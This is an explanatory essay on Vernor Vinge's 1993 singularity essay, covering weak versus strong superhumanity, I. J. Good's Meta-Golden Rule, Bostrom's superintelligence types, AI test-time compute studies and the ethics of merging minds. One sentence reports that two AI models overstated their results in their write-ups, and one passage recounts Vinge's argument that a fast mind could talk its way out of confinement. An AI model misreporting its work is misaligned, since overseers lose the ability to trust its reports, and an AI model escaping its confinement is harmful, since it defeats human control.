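# Vernor Vinge on strong superhumanity and I. J. Good's Meta-Golden Rule

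## What did Vinge write in 1993, and where do the two ideas appear?

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge discussed what may happen once technology creates minds more intelligent than human ones. Strong superhumanity and the Meta-Golden Rule both appear in this essay. Vinge called a mind strongly superhuman if it surpasses humans in kind and not only in speed. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster than a human brain. He credited the Meta-Golden Rule to the statistician I. J. Good and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

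Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* won a Hugo Award, the field's top prize, in 1993. By then he had been writing about the essay's subject for a decade. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at it in print. Good, a British colleague of Alan Turing, published an argument about self-improving machines in 1965, which Vinge quotes at length.

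Vinge wrote the essay for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers explained that they wanted speculative, long-range ideas and had picked four keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two fields. The four were Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the Mars researcher Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality. The organisers had in mind the technologies that people would need to explore space over the next thousand years. In his abstract, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

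### The Singularity and its date

Vinge thought the world was close to a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He called it the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and our models of the future fail. He saw four ways this could happen. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

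The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge based his thirty-year forecast mainly on this trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He attached no probability to that range, and success by any of the four routes would fulfill the forecast.

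Vinge used an analogy from evolution to explain why progress should speed up so much. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can imagine a course of action and reject it without living through it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from other animals. They could also create minds more intelligent than themselves, on a still shorter time scale.

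Vinge acknowledged that both the word "singularity" and the idea of a runaway predated him. The mathematician Stan Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

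In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

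Vinge accepted the mechanism but objected to the condition. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This objection leads to the Meta-Golden Rule, because if the machine is nobody's tool, what matters is how a superior treats its inferiors, and humans would be the inferiors.

### Where the two ideas come in

In the essay's second section, "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", Vinge first considered whether it might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had published well-known arguments against thinking machines. It was also unclear how much computing a brain does. At a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the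 day were already within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assumed, so the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If that last group was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to flatten out in the early 2000s. People would have some very powerful equipment but no Singularity, and they might see the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

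If the Singularity was possible, however, he thought nobody could stop it. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A government that feared the outcome and banned the research would only ensure that someone else got there first. Vinge relied heavily on this argument about competition but offered little support for it beyond its plausibility. He did not consider, for instance, whether rivals who all feared the same result might agree to hold back and check on one another.

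He also doubted that people could safely confine such machines. The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity first appears in an aside to that argument. He illustrated it with a dog's mind running at very high speed. He wrote that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. He promised to return to the matter later.

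Vinge wrote that if people could neither prevent the Singularity nor contain it, the result could be "pretty bad". Humanity might die out, and he thought even that might not be the most frightening possibility. He asked his audience to think of the different ways in which humans relate to animals. He thought a world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds at about the human level, as components of larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might be quite human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. These creatures might be the nearest thing left to what we now call human.

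The Meta-Golden Rule comes straight after this passage. Vinge introduced it with the warning that "at this late date the advice may be moot". He called the rule a "wonderful, paradoxical idea" and reported that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what a superior would gain by following it. His one positive claim for the rule was that if we were able to follow it, that might "in some sense" bear on how plausible such kindness is in this universe. This claim starts from human conduct, and Vinge did not predict that machines would be kind.

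Both ideas first appear in the essay's second section, in parentheses in the NASA text. Vinge left them undeveloped there and returned to them in the closing section. Summaries that credit the ideas to the closing section make an understandable mistake, since its title includes "Strong Superhumanity."

### From intelligence amplification to the closing question

Between the two sections, Vinge looked for a gentler path through the Singularity. He wrote that people could not prevent it but would be the ones to trigger it. Since even the largest avalanche starts with something small, they might be able to choose a better starting point. He examined intelligence amplification, which means reaching superhuman ability by joining people to computers and networks instead of building a separate AI.

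He thought this was already under way, mostly unnoticed by the people doing it. A person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test of the time. He also thought this was probably a much easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and building on ourselves should be simpler than working out what we are and then building a machine that is all of that. He proposed projects that a computer science department could have started immediately in 1993, such as letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments and designing group software that treats the group as a combined organism. The Internet was progressing fastest of the items on his list, and he thought it might bring on the Singularity before anything else did.

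Vinge also discussed a more distant prospect, direct connections to the brain, and gave figures for their bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between two minds, or two parts of one, in a given time. A link carrying 100 bits per second would already greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might yield about a million bits per second, but only if researchers understood the fine structure of vision and could precisely place an enormous web of electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder, and he suggested that the hardware might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was still forming. He proposed trying this in animals. Bandwidth becomes central to his account of strong superhumanity at the end of the essay.

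Vinge had hoped the survey would turn up some clearly safer approaches, and he admitted that it had not. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind that engineers built from scratch might turn out more benign than an enhanced person. Even the more egalitarian prospect of an Internet that wakes up along with all of humanity could be a nightmare. He felt sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

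The last section, "Strong Superhumanity and the Best We Can Ask for", starts from that position. Vinge put the dangers aside and supposed that people could shape the Singularity to their most extravagant hopes. He found that even then, strong superhumanity would upset some of our deepest notions of what a self is. He mentions the Meta-Golden Rule again near the end of the section, in part of a sentence. He thought that some notions of ethics would still apply in such a world, and he saw "just the glimmerings" of them in Good's rule, and perhaps in rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

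### What Vinge cut and what he put back

The essay has three versions, which differ in how they present Good's Meta-Golden Rule. The full text, in the NASA proceedings, includes the rule in both places and a note in which Vinge asks for help finding where Good had stated it.

*Whole Earth Review* printed a shorter version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), in its Winter 1993 issue. This version omits Good's Meta-Golden Rule from both passages where the longer one mentions it. The passage about human-level minds serving larger ones leads directly to the avalanche, and the closing section illustrates its glimmerings of an ethics with only the bandwidth idea. Stewart Brand, who commissioned the piece, wrote in his introduction that Vinge had revised it before sending it in, so Vinge probably made the cuts himself, though an editor may have made some of them.

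In 2003 Vinge added comments to the essay, and the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the annotated version as Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013). The wording closely follows the magazine version, but the first mention of the rule is back, and Vinge still calls the rule "wonderful" and "paradoxical". He is slightly less certain of the attribution, writing that he believes Good said something of the kind but that he cannot find the reference. This version no longer includes the remark that the advice may be moot, and the second mention of the rule, in the closing section, is still missing.

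There is little evidence that Vinge cut the Meta-Golden Rule from the magazine version because he had lost faith in it. The same revision removed many other asides, including a comparison of some future minds to whales and a daydream about a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities. An unsourced maxim that most of his friends did not believe was an obvious thing to drop from a shorter article. Vinge restored it ten years later, though nothing obliged him to. He did not restore the mention in the closing section, but that may mean only that he was annotating the short text and saw no need to change a sentence that read well enough. Meanwhile, he kept the full version, with both mentions, on his university web page.

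The cuts show that Vinge's argument doesn't need the Meta-Golden Rule. With both mentions gone, the closing section reaches the same conclusions by the same steps, so it would be wrong to quote the rule as his answer to how superhuman minds will behave. The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity, however, appears in all three versions, each time with the dog example and the statement that our best guesses about the world after the Singularity depend on this distinction.

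## Is a better mind different in kind from a faster one?

Vinge defined weak superhumanity exactly, as a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock, but he hardly defined strong superhumanity. He wrote that it "would be more than cranking up the clock speed" and admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. Near the end of the essay, he named one likely feature, the ability to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. He used a thought experiment about a dog to show that a mind's speed is distinct from its quality.

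### What a million-fold speed-up would give

Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He meant the number only as an illustration. At that speed, a prisoner would do a year's worth of thinking in 32 seconds and about 2,740 years' worth in a day. Three weeks would be enough for about 57,500 years of thought, more than ten times as long as people have had writing. If one of the masters spent ten seconds on a sentence, the prisoner would wait what would feel like nearly four months for the end of it.

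Vinge expected the fast mind to "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time, but gave no reason. Later, in a passage on immortality, he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. The fast mind would reach that age in a day or two of outside time. The two estimates of when the mind fails therefore differ by a factor of ten or more, unless it starts repeating itself on the second day and runs for another couple of weeks before failing. That reading is possible, but Vinge never connected the passages. He was probably guessing both times, from the same intuition that a mind that cannot grow will run out of new thoughts.

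Vinge's argument about confinement holds either way. He thought the prisoner would need some years of its own time to come up with advice that would set it free, and at this speed five of those years pass in under three minutes outside.

Burning out may also be less of a limit than Vinge supposed. An operator could save a copy of the mind while it was fresh, run it for an hour (114 years of thought), and then start the saved copy again with the notes from the last run. Human science works roughly like this, since each generation begins young and reads what the previous one wrote. People got from stone tools to quantum mechanics that way, with much the same brains for most of that time, so a series of minds that were only faster than ours could make a great deal of progress.

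### The dog argument

Vinge put his argument as a question: would a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, add up to any human insight? Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A dog living at normal speed never has a human insight, however long it lives.
2. A faster clock changes when a mind has its thoughts, but not which thoughts it can have.
3. So a thousand years of dog life, run fast, would contain no human insight.
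4. So speed need not supply an ability that a mind lacks.

A dog's mind sped up a million times would live through the thousand years in under nine hours, but it would still be a dog's mind, only with much more experience. The argument is sound up to this point.

Vinge's conclusion, however, was about minds above ours, so he needed a further premise, that some possible mind would have abilities people lack, as people have abilities dogs lack. The dog example doesn't establish this, because someone could accept all four steps and still think that the jump from animal to human was the only one of its kind. The example shows a large gap below us, and Vinge inferred by analogy that there is room for another above us.

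Vinge added in parentheses that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast, we might see something different. This implies that the dog lacks the ability because of how its mind is structured, which someone could change. A dog couldn't do the rewiring, but a team of human-level minds with 57,500 years might manage to rewire themselves, and weak superhumanity would then be a stage on the way to strong superhumanity. Max More, a philosopher who commented on the essay in 1998, was doubtful. According to Vinge's summary, More found human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote.

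### Could people understand a superhuman mind?

More's comment was part of a larger exchange. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week open discussion followed in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. This group mostly criticised Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas he was used to hearing that machines could never match human minds.

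Hanson, an economist, attacked the comparison of people to goldfish. A goldfish cannot understand us because it cannot think abstractly. People can, and they have language and a growing science of minds, so Hanson saw no reason why someone could not explain a better mind to them, at least in general terms and perhaps slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that unknowability is a very strong claim, because it rules out any knowledge of the world after the Singularity. He argued that if people build the superintelligence, they can influence its values, and knowing those values would let them predict a good deal of what it will do.

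Finney (1998), writing on the email list, took a middle position based on the comparison with insects. Butterflies don't understand what humans are doing, but they avoid large animals, which covers the human behaviour that matters most to them. Lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds while missing nearly all of their thinking. This is less comforting than Hanson's view, because simple predictions can miss serious dangers, just as avoiding large animals doesn't protect a butterfly from pesticide.

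Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In humans, the self-aware part is probably a small part of what goes on in the mind, and he suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Using the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of simpler agents, Vinge imagined a top agent, not much deeper than a person, making decisions from what a vastly more complicated society sends up to it. Such a superhuman would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good "intuition".

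If this reply is right, the creature would be much less unknowable, but the distinction between a better mind and a faster one would remain almost intact. The creature would still be strongly superhuman, because its advantage lies in what its lower levels can do, and speeding up a human mind would not add those abilities. People could talk to it and understand its decisions, but neither they nor the creature could fully explain where a good hunch came from.

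Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in Vinge's milder wording, "qualitatively less understandable", and argued about timing instead. He read Vinge as claiming that faster processors speed up progress. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had then become far faster over a century without much change in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking to make a difference, which was a fair answer in 1998 but one nobody could test.

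Vinge did not settle on the milder picture. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that the intelligence of the top players after the Singularity would be "beyond us". He still thought the rise of humans was the most recent comparable event, but he now saw a closer match in the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago. The Cambrian comparison fits poorly with a single scale from dog to human to superhuman. There may be many ways for a mind to differ in kind from ours, and some may be easier for us to follow than others.

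The physicist David Deutsch would deny that any mind could be superior in kind to ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares people to universal computers, which can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that minds able to create explanations are likewise equivalent in what they can understand, and that people can use tools to add the speed and memory they lack. If he is right, humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, no further threshold exists, and every superhuman mind would be a weakly superhuman one with more memory.

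Universality concerns what a mind can reach eventually, so this objection leaves out how long the mind would take. Suppose solving a problem means finding the right combination of *n* yes-or-no choices, and a mind tries all 2ⁿ combinations. A million-fold speed-up lets it handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A mind with a good sense of which combinations to try might solve problems with hundreds of choices, which the fast searcher would not finish in the lifetime of the sun. Both minds could be universal in Deutsch's sense, yet for practical purposes they would differ in kind. Deutsch could answer that the searcher can learn the better method once somebody has found it, and events in mathematics in 2026 give that answer some support.

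### Bostrom's versions of the distinction

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used half of Vinge's distinction. It described "what has been called 'weak superintelligence'", an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. Bostrom did not name the source of the term, but it was likely Vinge, whose own word was "superhumanity". Bostrom thought weak superintelligence would follow from human-level AI even if the software never improved, because each doubling of processor speed would double the speed of thought. With a doubling every eighteen months, Vinge's millionfold speedup would take about thirty years.

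"Strong superintelligence" appears only in a postscript that Bostrom added in October 2005. He wrote that an upload, a software copy of a particular human brain, would be weakly superintelligent if it ran on a fast computer. Someone might then enhance its architecture until it was functionally superior to human intelligence as well as faster. Vinge had made a similar point about uploads in the email discussion where Finney wrote about butterflies. He said that speeding them up would give "only weak superhumanity", and that the people involved would not become much greater within themselves.

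In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the pair with three types. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do tasks that humans cannot do in practice, whether or not it is faster at the tasks they can do. Speed corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity and quality to his strong superhumanity. The collective type is a change from Bostrom's view in 1998, when he did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences.

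Bostrom also generalized Vinge's aside about rewiring. He argued that each type of superintelligence is especially good at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually produce the others, so they can all indirectly achieve the same things. The distinction between weak and strong therefore matters less in the long run, though it could still matter a great deal to anyone living before that happens. Bostrom also gave a reason to take large speed-ups seriously. Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons, which makes Vinge's figure of a million look moderate.

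*Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, explains that the book also uses "strong superintelligence" for a level of ability beyond that of all human civilization combined. The term describes how capable a system is, so it does not mean the same as Vinge's strong superhumanity.

### Speed and quality in AI systems

Researchers can test part of this with AI systems by giving a weaker model more computing time and seeing whether it catches up with a stronger one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, try repeatedly to fix real software bugs, and checked the fixes with each project's own tests. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt result at the time. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, correct answers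 also kept appearing as the number of attempts grew, but the usual methods for picking them out stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared a small model given extra time with a model about 14 times larger, using the same total computation for each. The small model could win on problems it sometimes solved without the extra time, but on the hardest problems extra time helped very little. Similarly, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that models with additional training in reasoning did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them given enough attempts. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could give a model abilities it had lacked.

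These models are long out of date, but simple arithmetic explains much of the pattern. If a model succeeds on one attempt with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 1%, 250 attempts give a 92% chance. If *p* is one in a million, 250 attempts give almost no chance, while a million attempts give 63%. If *p* is zero, no number of attempts will produce a success. This last case is the dog argument, which is hard to apply because an outside observer can't easily tell a missing ability from a very rare one. Repeated attempts are also closer to Bostrom's collective type than to one mind thinking for longer, so they only partly match Vinge's weak superhumanity.

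In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder test. They asked whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen it. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the technique.

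The evidence that this is Vinge's fast dog, with much activity and little insight, is weaker than it first appears. Fifteen percent is not zero, and a few thousand dollars is a small research budget. Owen and Bye also chose the human method after it had succeeded, and most of people's new training ideas fail too. Extra experiments did not close the gap at this scale, but we don't know what a thousand times as many would do. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. According to that article, most evaluations in which agents do well use tasks where success is easy to verify.

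Mathematics has such a check. In *Open No More*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) described OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, which solved 372 major open problems. He noted that AI had solved under 10% of the problems it tried, but he still thought that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a formal proof. They serve mathematics as test suites serve software, so a system can fail often and still make progress. That may be part of why AI has gone so much further in proofs than in research that needs judgment about what is worth trying.

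Later that month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a result that bears directly on Hanson's argument with Vinge. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Under the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's method has an exponent of order *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. On large enough problems, a slow computer running this method would beat a computer a million times faster running a method bound by the supposed limit. The gain is theoretical, since Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the best practical solvers. But it came from a better idea, and faster hardware could not have replaced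 that idea.

People understood the idea quickly. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed at simplicity. A month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler refutation. People could simplify the machine's proof, which no dog has ever done with a human one. In this case, at least, the machine was ahead of people in finding the idea but not in being able to understand it, as Hanson and Deutsch would have expected.

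That one case may not be typical, because people hear most about the results they can simplify in a month. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (2026) posted its own refutation with a label saying that humans understood "some parts" of it. Checking a proof is also easier than understanding one. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalled spending many hours as a student on an early proof of a famous lemma until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked him for the intuition, he had none. A superhuman of the sort Vinge described in 1998 might regularly leave people in that position, able to confirm that a result was right without seeing how anyone would have thought of it.

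### The forecast for 2030

Vinge's prediction for 2005 to 2030 covered greater-than-human intelligence in general, so on a natural reading weak superhumanity would fulfil it. In his 2010 talk he kept those dates but described the event more strictly, as the creation of beings "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". No AI system meets that description in December 2026. Weak superhumanity has not clearly arrived either, because it requires speeding up a human-equivalent mind, and current systems are far better than people in some respects and worse in others. They settle questions that experts could not answer for decades. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

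Present failures are a poor guide to 2030, however. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, recalled writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. Less than five years later, it was finding the proofs itself. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except in the case of P versus NP, the central open problem of his field. He believes it needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own, which would be a missing ability of the kind the dog argument describes.

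In 1998 Vinge ranked failure as the second most likely outcome, because people might never learn to manage very complex software. He would bet on failure if programmers went on designing systems deterministically. But if the most powerful systems came from less predictable, biological methods, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe such systems in animal terms. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming step by step, took over much of AI research from 2012, within the fifteen years he gave.

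Bostrom was more cautious, and in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. The progress of 2026 is a good reason to raise that figure, though current systems are so uneven that it is hard to say by how much. If one of them becomes human-equivalent in every area before the end of 2030, weak superhumanity should follow almost at once, since its owners could run it faster than a person thinks. Vinge would then have been right about the date. But his expectations about the world afterwards depend on strong superhumanity, for which he gave no separate date.

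## What is the best outcome Vinge could imagine, and what troubled him about it?

In the closing section of his essay, Vinge described what he would wish for if people could shape the Singularity as they liked. Humans would become their own successors, and their knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. Humans who remained unaltered, whom he called stay-behinds, would be treated kindly. They might even appear to be masters of godlike slaves, though the slaves would presumably hold the real power.

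Progress would also continue. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted that progress would end, but he acknowledged that intelligence beyond the human level would overturn his forecast. Finally, people could be immortal, or at least live as long as they could make the universe survive. Vinge cited a 1979 paper in which the physicist Freeman Dyson calculated that life in an ever-expanding universe could go on thinking forever on a finite amount of energy, by thinking more and more slowly. Astronomers have since found that the expansion is speeding up, which makes Dyson's scheme much less promising.

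Vinge assumed that all these wishes would come true, and he was still troubled by two things.

### A life that has to grow

The first problem was immortality. Vinge thought a mind of fixed capacity would turn into a "tape loop," so a mind that lives indefinitely would have to grow. He asked how much "fellow-feeling" a mind that had grown great could have when it looked back at the soul it started as. The later mind would contain all of the original and vastly more.

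In a *Wired* interview from about 1995, which Kelly (2010) reposted as *Singular Visionary*, Vinge said that someone who became a million or a billion times bigger would resemble their present self about as much as an adult resembles a zygote. That, he said, was "beginning to sound like death again". Kevin Kelly, the interviewer, said it sounded more like birth, and asked whether a zygote dies to become a person. Vinge compared the self to a thimble of indigo dye poured into a bathtub, then a swimming pool, and finally the Atlantic.

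Kelly had a point, since nobody mourns the zygote, but a zygote has no plans or attachments. An adult who wants to live forever wants it for the sake of particular people and projects, and the later being may not care about any of them.

Vinge did not say how fast a mind would have to grow, and the rate makes a large difference. A mind that doubled every thousand years would be a million times bigger after twenty doublings, or 20,000 years, while one that added a single human's worth of capacity every thousand years would take a billion years. Slow growth would allow a very long life before the problem became serious, though not one as long as the universe's. In his 1998 replies to commentators, Vinge wrote that he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but that to live a million he would have to become something much greater. "I don't object!" he added, though he thought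 the goal was not quite what it had seemed.

The philosopher Bernard Williams had faced a similar choice in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He used the example of Elina Makropulos, an opera character whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three hundred years. Everything has come to bore her, and she refuses to take more of the elixir. Williams argued that an immortal person whose character stays the same will end up like her. If their character changes, their future may not satisfy any of the desires that made them want to go on living, so it is unclear why they should want it now. He concluded that it is a good thing people die. Vinge's argument has the same structure, but it starts from a mind's capacity rather than its desires, and Vinge was willing to accept the change.

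The philosopher A. G. Gorman thinks that even the best version of Williams's argument supports only the weaker claim that, although some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Vinge's successors could improve their odds by redesigning their own psychology. But then the person who enjoyed eternity might not be much like the one who had asked for it, which is Williams's other difficulty.

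Derek Parfit, another philosopher, doubted that "would it still be me?" is the right question. In *Personal identity* (1971), he wrote that a person's identity through time is all-or-nothing only in its logic, while in its nature it is a matter of degree. He distinguished two relations, which the lecture notes *Parfit on Identity and Continuity* explain in terms of memory. Two stages of a life are psychologically connected if their memories overlap directly, and continuous if a chain of overlapping stages links them. A woman of ninety may remember being fifty, and at fifty she may have remembered being ten, even if she has now forgotten her childhood. Continuity can extend without limit while connectedness fades. In *On "The importance of self-identity"*, also from 1971, Parfit suggested that people may be justified in not identifying with a distant self when the connections are weak.

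This fits Vinge's worry well, except that his growing mind could keep every memory the original had. There would be as many connections as ever, but they would make up almost none of the later mind, just as the dye is all still in the Atlantic but makes up almost none of it. The worry then depends on whether a mind can care about a very small part of itself. Many adults feel tenderly towards the four-year-old they once were, who contributes little to what they now know. This suggests that fellow-feeling can survive a good deal of dilution, though nobody has experienced a millionfold difference.

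### Minds that merge and divide

Vinge's second worry was that a strongly superhuman mind might not remain one mind with one history, as a mind that only grows would. Such minds could communicate at variable bandwidths, copy and merge pieces of an ego, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand. He thought this would make the new era deeply strange, even if people brought it about kindly.

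Vinge wrote that his best outcome would be a place where people could truly know one another, but that from another angle it was a lot like his worst case, in which human-level minds serve as components of larger ones. Both outcomes contain large minds with human-sized parts. Vinge did not say how the two differ, but an obvious possibility is whether a part can leave, or share in what the whole knows.

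Vinge concluded that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only narrow links between them. This is plausible for some moral ideas. If one mind robs another and the two then merge, nobody is left to punish or compensate. But suffering is bad whether the sufferer is a whole person or a temporary piece of one, so part of the old frame would still apply.

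Parfit had drawn a similar conclusion about people as they are now. Moral philosophers often appeal to the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain does not simply make up for another's loss. Steuwer (2020) writes in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that Parfit thought his view of identity should lead us to deny the importance of this idea. Steuwer does not think moral theory depends on Parfit's view in that way. Vinge was more conservative than Parfit, since he expected the usual frame to fail only once minds stopped being isolated.

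To replace the old frame, Vinge had only two hints of an ethics, Good's Meta-Golden Rule and the idea of telling self from others by bandwidth. He introduced the bandwidth idea with "perhaps" and did not formulate a rule. A simple version would be that two minds are one self when information passes between them about as freely as it does within each. The Tines, doglike creatures in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, are like this. The members of a pack exchange thoughts by ultrasound and together make up one person, while separate packs keep their distance and talk.

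Evidence from human brains gives the idea some support. About 200 million nerve fibres link the two hemispheres. When surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, one hemisphere can sometimes respond to a picture that the other has no information about. Yet these patients mostly go on living as one person, so a self can apparently survive with a much narrower link. A wide link also isn't enough to create a single self, since the optic nerve carries far more information than speech does, but watching a film doesn't merge the viewer with it. A workable rule would probably require information to flow both ways and to affect what both sides decide.

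### Competition without death

In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) argued more fully that such a world could be kind. He wrote the essay for a British science fiction convention whose theme was evolution, and he wanted to show that one creature can succeed in evolution without another's death.

Vinge's first example was bacteria. They compete and consume one another, but they also exchange genes directly across a very wide range of types, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. He compared them to a library that holds some four billion years of solutions. Free oxygen drove the strictly anaerobic bacteria from the open surface almost two billion years ago, but they still live in places that oxygen does not reach. His second example was the business corporation. Companies compete mainly through knowledge, and others can often use what the losers know. Unlike bacteria,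 companies come in a huge range of sizes and can grow or shrink.

He then imagined a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which the boundaries between selves would keep shifting. Competition there would be "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate". Very large minds could form to work on a hard problem, then break up into smaller "souls", perhaps human-sized, for tasks that needed mobility or allowed little communication.

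Suppose a large mind near Earth wants to explore two of Jupiter's moons, Io and Europa. A radio signal takes over half an hour to get there, too long for close contact, so the mind splits off two human-sized minds, each with the memories and skills it needs. They work for ten years with little contact. If each stores its experience at a million bits per second, it ends up with about 40 terabytes. Sending that home at the same speed would take another ten years, but a link a thousand times faster would need less than four days. The explorers are in effect separate people until the link is fast enough for the large mind to take them back in.

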